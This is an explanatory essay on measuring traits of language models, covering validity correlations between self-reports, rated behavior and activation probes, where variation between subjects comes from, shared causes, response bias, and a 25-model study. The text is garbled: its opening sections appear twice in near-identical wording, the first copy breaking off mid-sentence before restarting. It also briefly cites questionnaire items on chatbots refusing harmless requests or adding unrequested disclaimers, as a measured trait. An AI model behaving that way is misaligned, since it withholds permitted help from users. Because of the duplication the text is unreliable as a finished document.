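# Where the Variation Comes From When Measures of Language Model Traits Are Correlated

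## Why agreement between measures needs subjects that differ

Researchers often describe large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with words first used for people, such as cautious, generous and talkative. They can measure such a trait by asking the model about itself, scoring what it does, or reading its internal state.

A *self-report* is a model's answers to questions about itself, usually ratings on a scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked models mid-conversation how happy they were right now, from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than taking the single digit the model printed. A *behavioral measure* is a score for what the model does in a task, either counted directly or assigned by raters. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had a small open model,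 Qwen 2.5-7B, play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give another. They recorded the dollars given and had a second model rate each answer for altruism from 0 to 100.

A *probe* is a direction in the space of a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers use an activation's projection onto that direction as a score for the trait. To build their happiness probe, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two instructions, one to be happy and one to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the difference by how much the activations varied within each set.

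Any of these measures may pick up something other than the trait. A self-rating may reflect how the model was trained to talk about itself, a rater may reward warm wording, and a probe may respond to the tone of the instructions used to build it. So researchers check one measure against another. If a self-rating and a game both measure altruism, subjects that rate themselves as more altruistic should also give more in the game. The usual summary is a *validity correlation*, the correlation across subjects between two different measures meant to capture the same trait. A *subject* is whatever counts as one data point, which may be a model, a persona, a steering setting, a trained variant or a turn in a conversation. The choice of subject matters because a correlation describes differences between subjects, and with language models the researcher usually decides where those differences come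 from.

### Agreeing on one trait, disagreeing on others

The logic of the check comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Two measures of the same trait, made by different methods, should correlate clearly above zero (*convergent agreement*). That correlation should also be higher than either measure's correlations with measures of other traits (the *discriminant check*), at least when the methods differ and ideally even when they are the same. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method was used.

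Agreement alone is not enough because every test score depends on the procedure as well as the trait. Classmates may give a pupil they like high marks for everything. In one old data set that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, classmates' ratings of two different traits, courtesy and honesty, correlated .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of the same trait.

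Even in good data, a measure of one trait can correlate more with a measure of a different trait than with another measure of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske's best example came from 124 clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-rated assertiveness correlated .46 with the teammates' ratings of assertiveness, which looks respectable for such different raters, but it correlated .48 with the teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

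Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep these comparisons in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, but object to running them on raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error. They estimate the correlations with that error removed and add significance tests.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the older criteria to language models. Its subjects are personas, with 75 in each of 20 combinations of a model and a way of writing the personas. Testing six personality facets with three pairs of methods in each combination gives 360 tests. The average convergent correlation was .73, and the correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. Only 68% also passed the discriminant comparisons. In about three tests out of ten, two methods agreed about a facet but did not distinguish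 it from the other facets.

### Where the subjects come from

All of this presupposes subjects that differ. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (SD of X × SD of Y)

If every subject has the same score on one measure, the numerator and denominator of r are both zero, so r is undefined. For example, a single model that always rates its generosity at 7 and always gives away $15 has a score on each measure, but no correlation can be computed between them. Running the model a hundred times changes little. If its answers vary from run to run, r can be computed, but there is no reason to expect the ratings to vary with the dollar amounts.

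Even when subjects differ on a trait, correlations between measures of it will be lower if the range is narrow. Campbell and Fiske wrote that their approach "assumes adequate sampling of individuals". They saw this problem in the clinical students, whose self-ratings bunched toward the favorable end of the scale, which was one reason those ratings agreed less well with the others. They considered it worse for the range to be narrowed unevenly across traits than for it to be narrowed equally on all of them. If a group varies widely in talkativeness but hardly at all in honesty, the talkativeness questionnaire will look better than the honesty questionnaire, even if the two are equally good.

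Psychologists deal with this by testing many people. People already differ without the researcher's intervention, many are available to test, and one person's stray answer usually tells you nothing about the next person's. Marsh and colleagues, for example, illustrated their method on 18,047 cases from an international study of school students.

Language models have no obvious equivalent. There are far fewer of them, and many share a developer, a parent model or much of their training data. A model will also take on a different character when prompted to, so it isn't clear that the trait belongs to the model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists the lack of stable respondent traits and the non-independence of observations among the problems that classical psychometrics does not address. He advises defining the unit of analysis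 before running the study. He also warns that significance can be inflated when responses barely vary, so low variance can mislead in more than one direction.

In practice researchers pick out differences or make them. There are four main ways.

| Source of variation | One subject | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | A model | Weights, training data, often the developer | The questions and tasks |
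| Persona prompts | A persona, meaning one model answering under one description | The text ahead of the questions | The weights |
| Activation steering | A steering strength | The activations while the model generates text | The weights, and usually the prompt |
| Further training | A trained variant, a copy of the model with altered weights | The weights | The starting model, and the questions and tasks |

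To steer the model, Sun and Zhang computed a direction x for altruism, much as one builds a probe. While the model was writing its answer, they replaced the activation a at one layer with a + βx, where β ranged from −5 to 5. If we average the answers produced at each value of β, each value can serve as one subject in a correlation between, for example, rated altruism and dollars given.

A fifth source of variation is ordinary conversation, where nobody tries to shift the model in a particular direction and each turn is a data point. Martorell and Bianchi took their data points from 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models.

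### What goes into the correlation

A small model shows why the choice matters. Let T be the trait, X a self-report and Y a behavioral measure, and write

X = aT + cU + error

Y = bT + dU + error

The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each measure responds to the trait. U is a *shared cause*, meaning something other than the trait that the source of variation changes and that affects both measures. The coefficients c and d measure how strongly U affects each one. For example, if a persona description contains the word "generous", the model may tick the generous box on a questionnaire and use warmer phrases, which a rater scores as generosity, without becoming more willing to give anything away.

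Assume that T, U and the two errors are independent of one another across subjects. Multiplying out the covariance of X and Y gives a term in T with T, a term in U with U, and a set of cross terms, all of which are zero by independence. What remains is

r = (ab var T + cd var U) / (SD of X × SD of Y)

where the variance of X is a² var T + c² var U + var(error), and likewise for Y with b and d.

In this setup a and b belong to the instruments, and var T, the *trait variance*, belongs to the set of subjects. A validity correlation therefore depends on both. (Independence of T and U is a charitable assumption. If a persona raises both at once, a further term, (ad + bc) cov(T, U), appears on top.)

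Some invented numbers make the point. Set every coefficient to 1 and give each single answer an error variance of 1.

| Trait variance | Shared-cause variance | Answers averaged per subject, on each measure | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | .20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | .80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25 | .86 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | .96 |

In the top two rows, the measures are the same and only the trait variance differs. When the trait variance is 0.25, each measure has variance 1.25, so r = 0.25/1.25 = .20. When it is 4, each measure has variance 5, so r = 4/5 = .80. A researcher working with a few similar models would conclude that the questionnaire is close to useless, while one who had told a single model to play saints and misers would conclude that it works well.

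Averaging repeated measurements also raises the correlation, by reducing error variance. If both measures are averaged over 25 observations per subject, each has an error variance of 1/25, or 0.04, and r rises to 0.25/0.29 = .86. Averaging only the self-reports and leaving the behavior at one observation per subject gives an r of .42. Studies may well end up with this imbalance, because behavior usually costs more to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave every questionnaire item to every model 30 times, and the scores were almost perfectly stable from run to run (r of at least .965). The human ratings of behavior were harder to obtain, and their reliability, the share of their variance that is not error, ranged from .31 to .62 depending on the trait.

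Averaging runs does not add subjects. Contreras collected 258,097 answers, but the correlation between self-report and behavior still had 25 data points, one per model. For this reason, when he analyzed 15 runs per model together, he gave each run a weight of 1/15. Averaging also removes only the error that differs from one run to the next. If a badly worded item shifts one model's score by the same amount in every run, the mean of 30 runs is off by that amount too.

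Averaging also doesn't change the trait variance. The standard deviation across subjects in the third row of the table is a quarter of that in the second row, yet the correlation is higher (.86 against .80). The higher correlation is not evidence of a better questionnaire or of larger differences between subjects. Reports of r need to include the spread of the scores and the number of answers averaged into each score.

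The last two rows are worrying because the subjects do not differ in the trait at all, yet a shared cause alone produces a correlation of .50, or .96 after averaging. A shared cause can also lower the correlation. If U raises the self-report and lowers the behavior (c = 1, d = −1), with trait variance 0.25 and shared-cause variance 1, the correlation is −.33, even though both measures respond to the trait as intended.

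A discriminant check helps here because it shows how much of the agreement comes from the shared cause. Suppose the trait has variance 0.25, and the shared cause U has variance 1 and raises both measures. The validity correlation is then 1.25/2.25 = .56. The correlation between the same self-report and a behavioral measure of an unrelated trait, which has the same variance and which U also raises, is 1/2.25 = .44. Most of the .56 therefore comes from U rather than the trait. Campbell and Fiske made the same argument about overlapping methods. They argued that the overlap raises every correlation between the methods, including the validity correlations, so one can interpret only how far the validity correlations exceed the others.

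*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, has real figures of this kind, for yes-or-no scores of whether each of nine symptoms was assessable under five protocols. Same-trait correlations across protocols averaged .738, and different-trait correlations within a protocol averaged .309. Subtracting each participant's own mean brought these to .620 and −.069. A general difference between participants, with some of them more assessable on everything, seems to account for nearly all of the agreement between different traits and a smaller part of the agreement on the same one. I would discount the drop to −.069 somewhat, since

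## Why agreement between measures needs subjects that differ

Researchers often describe large language models with words first used for people, such as "cautious," "generous" and "talkative." They can measure these traits by asking a model about itself, scoring what it does, or reading its internal state.

A *self-report* is a model's answers to questions about itself, usually ratings on a scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked models mid-conversation how happy they were right now, from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than using the single digit the model printed. A *behavioral measure* is a score for what the model does in a task, either counted or assigned by raters. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, play the Dictator Game, in which one player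 receives $100 and decides how much to give another. They recorded the dollars given and had a second model rate each answer's altruism from 0 to 100.

A *probe* is a direction in the space of a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers use the projection of an activation onto that direction as a score for the trait. Martorell and Bianchi built their happiness probe by having a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two instructions, one to be happy and one to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the difference by how much the activations varied within each set.

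Each of these measures may pick up something other than the trait. A rating may reflect how training taught the model to talk about itself, a rater may reward warm wording, and a probe may respond to the tone of the instructions used to build it. So researchers check one measure against another. If a self-rating and a game both measure altruism, subjects that rate themselves more altruistic should also give more in the game. Researchers usually summarize this agreement with a *validity correlation*, the correlation across subjects between two different measures meant to capture the same trait. A *subject* is whatever counts as one data point, which may be a model, a persona, a steering setting, a trained variant or a turn in a conversation. The choice of subject matters because a correlation describes differences between subjects, and with language models the researcher usually decides where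 those differences come from.

### Agreeing on one trait, disagreeing on others

The check comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero (*convergent agreement*). That correlation should also be higher than either measure's correlations with measures of other traits by different methods, and ideally by the same method too (the *discriminant check*). Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations among traits to show the same pattern for every method.

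Agreement alone is not enough because every test score depends on the procedure as well as the trait. Classmates may give a pupil they like high marks for everything. In an old data set reprinted by Campbell and Fiske, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Campbell and Fiske also found a failure in more favorable data, from 124 clinical psychology students who had rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-rated assertiveness correlated .46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, which looks respectable for such different raters, but it correlated slightly more strongly, at .48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

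Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep these comparisons but object to using raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error. They estimate the correlations with the error removed and add significance tests.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the older criteria to language models. Its subjects are personas, 75 for each of 20 combinations of a model and a way of constructing personas. Six personality facets and three pairs of methods bring the total to 360 tests. The convergent correlation averaged .73 and was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. Only 68% also passed the discriminant comparisons, so in about three tests out of ten, two methods clearly agreed about a facet without distinguishing it from other facets.

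### Where the subjects come from

All of this presupposes subjects that differ. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (SD of X × SD of Y)

If every subject has the same score on one measure, the numerator and denominator of r are both zero, so r is undefined. For example, if a single model always rates its generosity at 7 and always gives away $15, we can't compute a correlation between the two measures, even from a hundred runs. If its answers varied from run to run, we could compute r, but we would have no reason to expect higher ratings to coincide with larger gifts.

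Correlations for a trait are also lower when the sample varies only a little on it. Campbell and Fiske wrote that the approach "assumes adequate sampling of individuals". They saw this problem in the clinical students, whose self-ratings bunched toward the favorable end of the scale. This was one reason those ratings agreed less well with the others. They considered a narrow range on only some traits worse than a narrow range on all of them. If a group varies widely in talkativeness but hardly at all in honesty, the talkativeness questionnaire will look better than the honesty questionnaire, even if the two are equally good.

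Psychologists deal with this by testing many people. People already differ before a study begins, there are many of them, and chance errors in one person's answers are usually unrelated to those in another's. Marsh and colleagues, for example, illustrated their method on 18,047 cases from an international study of school students.

Language models have no obvious equivalent. There are far fewer of them, and many share a developer, a parent model or much of their training data. A model will also take on a different character when prompted to, so it isn't clear that the trait belongs to the model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists problems that classical psychometrics does not address, including respondents without stable traits and observations that are not independent. Lin advises researchers to define the unit of analysis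 before running the study, and warns that low variance in the responses can inflate significance, which means that low variance can mislead in more than one direction.

In practice researchers pick out differences or make them. There are four main ways.

| Source of variation | One subject | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | A model | Weights, training data, often the developer | The questions and tasks |
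| Persona prompts | A persona, meaning one model answering under one description | The text ahead of the questions | The weights |
| Activation steering | A steering strength | The activations while the model generates text | The weights, and usually the prompt |
| Further training | A trained variant, a copy of the model with altered weights | The weights | The starting model, and the questions and tasks |

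To steer the model, Sun and Zhang computed a direction x for altruism, much as one builds a probe. While the model was writing its answer, they replaced the activation a at one layer with a + βx, where β ranged from −5 to 5. After the answers at each value of β are averaged, that value can serve as one subject in a correlation between, say, rated altruism and dollars given.

Variation can also come from ordinary conversation, where researchers neither change the model nor assign it a persona. Each turn is a data point. Martorell and Bianchi used turns from 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models.

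### What goes into the correlation

A little algebra shows why the choice matters. Let T be the trait, X a self-report and Y a behavioral measure, and write

X = aT + cU + error

Y = bT + dU + error

The coefficients a and b give the strength of each measure's response to the trait, and c and d give the strength of its response to U. U is a *shared cause*, a factor other than the trait that affects both measures and is changed by the source of variation. Suppose a persona description contains the word "generous". The model may tick the generous box on a questionnaire and use warmer phrases, which a rater scores as generosity, without becoming any more willing to give things away.

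Assume that T, U and the two errors are independent of one another across subjects. Multiplying out the covariance of X and Y gives a term in T with T, a term in U with U, and a set of cross terms, all of which are zero by independence. What remains is

r = (ab var T + cd var U) / (SD of X × SD of Y)

where the variance of X is a² var T + c² var U + var(error), and likewise for Y with b and d.

In this setup a and b belong to the instruments, and var T, the *trait variance*, belongs to the set of subjects. A validity correlation therefore depends on both. (Independence of T and U is a charitable assumption. If a persona raises both at once, a further term, (ad + bc) cov(T, U), appears in the numerator.)

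Now some invented numbers. Set every coefficient to 1 and give each single answer an error variance of 1.

| Trait variance | Shared-cause variance | Answers averaged per subject, on each measure | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | .20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | .80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25 | .86 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | .96 |

If two measures have no shared cause other than the trait, and each has an error variance of 1, then a trait variance of 0.25 gives each measure a variance of 1.25 and a correlation of r = 0.25/1.25 = .20. With a trait variance of 4, the same two measures correlate at r = 4/5 = .80. A researcher who tested a few similar models would conclude that the questionnaire is close to useless, while one who told a single model to play saints and misers would conclude that it works well.

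Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error instead. The mean of 25 measurements has an error variance of 1/25, or 0.04, so averaging both measures this way raises r to 0.25/0.29 = .86. Averaging only the self-reports, with one observation of behavior per subject, raises it to only .42. Studies may well do this, because behavior usually takes more effort to measure. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), every model answered every questionnaire item 30 times, and the scores were almost perfectly stable across runs (r of at least .965). The human ratings of behavior were scarcer, and their reliability, the share of their variance that is not error, ranged from .31 to .62 depending on the trait.

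Averaging repeated runs does not add subjects. Contreras collected 258,097 answers, but the correlation between self-report and behavior still had only 25 data points, one per model. Averaging also does not remove error that repeats in every run. If a badly worded item shifts one model's score by the same amount each time, the mean of 30 runs is shifted by that amount too.

It also leaves the trait variance unchanged. The standard deviation among the subjects with the correlation of .86 is only a quarter of that among the subjects with the correlation of .80. The higher correlation is therefore not evidence of a better questionnaire or of larger differences between subjects. Readers cannot tell why r is higher unless they also see the spread of the scores and the number of answers behind each score.

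The bottom of the table is more worrying because the subjects there do not differ in the trait at all, yet a shared cause alone produces a correlation of .50, or .96 after averaging. A shared cause can also reduce agreement. If U raises the self-report and lowers the behavior (c = 1, d = −1), the correlation is −.33 when the trait variance is 0.25 and the shared-cause variance is 1, even though both measures respond to the trait as intended.

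The discriminant check helps here. If those two variances stay the same but U raises both measures, the validity correlation is 1.25/2.25 = .56. The same self-report would correlate 1/2.25 = .44 with a behavioral measure of an unrelated trait, if that measure has the same variance and U also raises it. Most of the .56 therefore does not come from the trait. Campbell and Fiske similarly argued that when methods overlap, the overlap raises every correlation between them, but one can still interpret how far the validity correlations exceed the others.

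*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, reports yes-or-no scores for whether each of nine symptoms was assessable under five protocols. Correlations between protocols for the same symptom averaged .738, and correlations between different symptoms within a protocol averaged .309. Subtracting each participant's mean lowered these averages to .620 and −.069. Some participants were more assessable overall, which probably explains much of the correlation between different symptoms and a smaller part of the correlation for the same symptom. The drop to −.069 may overstate this effect, because subtracting the mean makes each participant's scores sum to zero, so they cannot all rise together.

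The check detects a shared cause only if that cause also affects measures of other traits. A persona description that mentions only generosity may raise only the generosity measures, and the resulting correlations look just like those of a real trait.

### Between models and within one model

Each data point in a *between-model correlation* is a different model, while each data point in a *within-model correlation* is a different condition of the same model. The two correlations are different quantities and can have opposite signs, though people sometimes treat the within-model correlation as an easier-to-obtain version of the between-model one.

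Suppose four models rate their own talkativeness from 1 to 10 under three instructions, and human raters use the same scale to score how talkative the models' writing is. Each cell gives the self-rating and then the raters' score.

| Model | "Be brief" | No instruction | "Be expansive" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 | 2, 7 | 3, 8 | 2, 7 |
| B | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 4, 8 |
| C | 5, 2 | 6, 3 | 7, 4 | 6, 3 |
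| D | 7, 3 | 8, 4 | 9, 5 | 8, 4 |

Within each model, the two scores rise together point for point, so their correlation is +1. Across the four model means, the correlation is −.76, because the models with high self-reported talkativeness are mostly the terse ones. The correlation across all twelve points is −.54. The covariance of the twelve points (−2.83) is the sum of the covariance of the model means (−3.50) and the average covariance within models (+0.67), and in this example the differences between models are much larger.

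This can happen for ordinary reasons. An instruction to be expansive changes how much a model writes, and the model's description of itself changes to match. Different models, however, may describe themselves differently mostly because their developers trained them to present themselves differently, which may be unrelated to how much they write. In the formula, var T and var U differ between the two levels, and c and d may too.

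In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) separated variation within models from variation between them by regressing the behavior of eleven models on each model's average self-report and on the deviations from that average. In a test of implicit bias, the standardized slope on the stated intention to categorize without bias was −.63 within models and −.03 between them. In a card game with risky choices, the association with self-rated neuroticism was instead stronger between models. Models with higher average neuroticism took less risk (a slope of .63 in the expected direction), while the slope within models was .05 at most. Kocielnik and colleagues call the between-model comparison underpowered because it rests on only eleven points, so the size of the contrast is less certain than the need to analyze the two levels separately.

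Two measures taken over the course of a conversation can also appear to agree or disagree depending on whether the analysis adjusts for time. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, happiness ratings rose on average from the first turn to the tenth, while happiness probe scores fell. Once they adjusted for the turn, higher ratings went with higher probe scores in all eight models, though weakly.

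Someone choosing between models based on a questionnaire needs the between-model correlation, while someone who wants to know whether a prompt that shifts a model's self-rating also shifts its behavior needs the within-model correlation. Pooling the twelve points above gives neither correlation, and it treats dependent observations as independent, which Lin calls pseudoreplication.

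## Comparing 25 different models

Testing many different models is the closest equivalent to testing many people. The models already differ before the study begins, because developers built them for their own purposes. Nobody told one model to be talkative and another to be terse, so a questionnaire and a behavioral test can't agree merely because both respond to such an instruction.

Contreras compared 25 models from 17 developers. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. For 240 of them, the model rated its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. He then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to sort 100 of the 240 statements into five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness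 and verbosity.

For the behavioral measure, he sent each model 20 everyday messages, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. In one message, a user planned to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in another, a user asked when the Roman Empire fell. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the answers on all five traits, but none judged answers from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people gave 906 ratings, covering 300 of the answers.

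Across the 25 models, self-reports barely agreed with the human ratings. The validity correlation averaged .09 over the five traits, with a 95% confidence interval of −.07 to .18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with so few models its interval ran from −.18 to .70.

### The models did behave differently

The 25 models probably did behave differently from one another, because ratings by people and by the model judges correlated .51 on average, with an interval of .28 to .66. If the models had all behaved alike, the differences between their average ratings would have been mostly chance, and two separate groups of raters would have been unlikely to put the models in a similar order. A correlation near zero is therefore unlikely to mean that there were no differences for a questionnaire to predict.

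The agreement between people and judges shows that the answers differed from model to model in ways both groups could see. Agreement was strongest for guardedness, at .63, and the interval included zero only for deference. Both groups may have responded to the length or polish of the models' text, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were rating exactly the trait named on the scale.

The models also differed in how they described themselves. Average responsiveness scores ranged from 1.49 to 3.79 on the five-point scale. Deference scores varied least, and all were below 2, so they differed only in how firmly each model rejected a deferential description of itself.

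A third possibility is that the human ratings were too noisy. Contreras estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing them. He then divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which is the highest correlation possible given those reliabilities.

| Trait | What the raters judged | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected |
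|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Whether the answer fitted the user's situation | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | Whether the model deferred to the user's judgment | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | Whether the model held back from the request | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | Whether the approach was original | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Whether the answer gave more than the user asked for | .31 | .71 |

People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait and agreed with the judges about it most closely, yet the models' descriptions of themselves did not help predict it. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

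The corrected figure for verbosity looks much better, but I would not put much weight on it. It depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below the average and which people also rated the least verbose of the 25. Recomputing the uncorrected correlation from the per-model scores Contreras published gives .35 rather than his .40, and removing Nano lowers it to about .11.

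Word counts show a similar pattern. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the average length of a model's answers, while human ratings of verbosity correlated .44 with it. Self-reported guardedness correlated more strongly with length, at .46. Discriminant checks are meant to detect this kind of result, although Contreras computed 30 such correlations and would expect one or two to reach significance by chance.

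The behavioral test had limits too. It used only 20 messages, and a model may respond to a survey differently than it responds to a worried parent or a home cook. But the self-reports were inconsistent even without the behavioral test. On matched topics, scores from the agree-or-disagree statements correlated −.07 on average with scores from the scenarios, so the two ways of asking a model about itself ranked the models in unrelated orders.

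### The broad assistant difference

Using different models avoids the shared causes introduced by an experimenter's instruction but adds others. Two models from different developers usually differ in size, training data and *post-training*, the stage where developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. A researcher can't change one of these while holding the rest fixed, as they can when writing a prompt.

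One likely shared cause is how thoroughly a developer has trained the model to be a good assistant. That training can teach a model to tailor its answers and sound attentive, and also to describe itself as attentive. Self-reported and rated attentiveness would then rise together across models, even if the questionnaire contained no information about attentiveness beyond this general difference in training. Questionnaire scores would also tend to correlate with ratings of helpfulness, warmth and anything else that this training improves.

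Contreras tested whether the models' country of origin, architecture or size could explain their self-reports more simply. None of these predicted the scores after correction for the number of tests. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that such differences don't matter. He also had no direct measure of post-training.

His responsiveness results are the best hint of a broad assistant difference. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, even though the judges' and human ratings correlated .59 with each other.

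A small example shows how this pattern can arise without contradiction. Let T and U be two independent qualities of a model's answers, each with a variance of 1. Suppose human ratings reflect only T, self-reports reflect only U, and judges' ratings equal T + U. With no measurement error, the judges' ratings correlate 1/√2 ≈ .71 with both the human ratings and the self-reports, but the human ratings and self-reports are uncorrelated. T might be how well an answer fits the user's situation, and U might be a style that language models associate with a helpful assistant.

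Contreras tested whether the data require a second quality like U. Suppose instead that a single quality lies behind all three measures, and that their correlations with it are s for the self-report, h for the human ratings and j for the judges' ratings, none of them negative. Then

self-report with humans = sh

self-report with judges = sj

humans with judges = hj

The product of the last two correlations is shj², which can't exceed sh because j can't exceed 1. If a single quality explained all three correlations, the self-reports would therefore correlate with the human ratings at no less than the product of the other two correlations. Contreras puts that minimum at .32, but the observed correlation was .18.

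The shortfall suggests that the judges and the self-reports share something that the human ratings lack, but its interval ran from −.36 to .07, so a single quality remains possible. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gave p = .042, which would not be significant after correction for testing five traits. An earlier version of the analysis formally rejected the single quality, but Contreras found that he had scored some items in the wrong direction, and the result weakened when he fixed the error.

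It isn't clear what the second quality is, if there is one. When Contreras controlled for answer length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose from .53 to .67. He suggests that the models learned a common standard in training for how a helpful assistant sounds. That would fit, since the judges are also post-trained language models, but these data can't distinguish it from other explanations.

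Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who had checked the responsiveness scale only against model judges would have reported a validity correlation of .53 and probably called the scale promising. The scale's correlation with human judgments is .18.

### Models that agree with everything

Some models also tend to choose the high end of a scale and others the low end, whatever the statement is about. This *response bias* has little to do with being a good assistant. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured it in 56 models.

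They relied on questionnaires that ask about a trait in both directions. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while a respondent with a habit of agreeing will agree with both. On a five-point scale, if θ is the trait and b the bias, then on average

worry items = θ + b

calm items = 6 − θ + b

If the trait θ and the bias b are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is var b − var θ. The averages are therefore negatively correlated when respondents differ mainly in anxiety and positively correlated when they differ mainly in their habit of agreeing. The correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the 56 models.

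Meyer and colleagues convert this correlation, ρ, into the share of variance due to bias:

var b / (var θ + var b) = (1 + ρ)/2

For the anxiety items, this gives 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% between people. These percentages are shares of the variance from trait and bias combined, not of all the variation in the answers. The sample included many small models, and five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without those five. The ten proprietary models were less biased, though still unlike people.

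This matters for Contreras's results because none of his five scales can separate the trait from the bias. Under his published scoring key, a model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing with any of that scale's 29 statements, and its deference score by disagreeing with any of that scale's 26. On the other three scales, agreeing with any statement raises the score. To get a top score for responsiveness, a model must reject both the statement that it treats instructions as a starting point and the statement that it follows them exactly.

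Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, illustrates the problem. It had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, because its average agreement with those 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5. Several of those statements describe keeping answers short. Gemma also had the highest verbosity score, 4.35, because it agreed with statements about giving extra background and caveats.

The correlations between the scales partly fit this explanation. Response bias should make responsiveness and deference rise together, and both should fall as the other three scales rise. The three largest correlations have the expected signs: .43 for responsiveness with deference, −.63 for responsiveness with boldness, and −.64 for deference with guardedness. The others are no larger than .28 in size, so a single habit of agreeing can't explain all the differences. Contreras acknowledges that such a habit may inflate the scales' consistency,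 but reports a gap of at most 0.22 points between statements written in opposite directions. A small average gap is only partly reassuring, because Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, which can cancel in an average.

How a habit of choosing high numbers affects a validity correlation depends on the behavioral measure. In Contreras's study, models wrote ordinary answers and someone else rated them, so the habit could not directly affect the behavioral scores. It would add variance unrelated to the trait to the self-reports, pulling the correlation toward zero. Averaging over repeated runs would not remove that variance, because it is stable across runs.

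If the behavioral task also asks the model to choose between labeled options, the bias can become a shared cause of both scores. A model that favors option B may look like a risk-taker in a lottery task only because B is the risky lottery. Meyer and colleagues found that behavioral tasks were no less prone to this bias than questionnaires, although a model's bias was less consistent between the two kinds of measure than within either one.

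The broad assistant difference may also contribute to the correlation indirectly. If better post-training makes a model less likely to agree with every statement and also improves its answers, it would raise both the model's score on Contreras's responsiveness scale and the judges' ratings. Adding responsiveness statements that models should agree with would be a straightforward test of this conjecture.

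### Only 3% of the variance

The differences between models may also be very small. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed whether the content of five Big Five questionnaires suited language models. The original human items were unsuitable because many presuppose a human life, but items adapted for language models could be suitable. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

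The 3% is a ratio:

variance between models / total variance in scores

The 3% is a share of the variation, not the size of the difference between models on the scale or the percentage of models with distinct personalities. It isn't enough to predict how strongly two measures will correlate, because that also depends on what makes up the other 97%.

Suppose the 97% were random noise, independent from one answer to the next. Two single answers from the same model would then correlate only .03 across models. Averaging could still rescue the measure. The reliability of an average of k answers would be

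0.03k / (1 + 0.03(k − 1))

which is .48 for 30 answers and .90 for 300. A researcher would need a lot of data, but could recover the differences between models.

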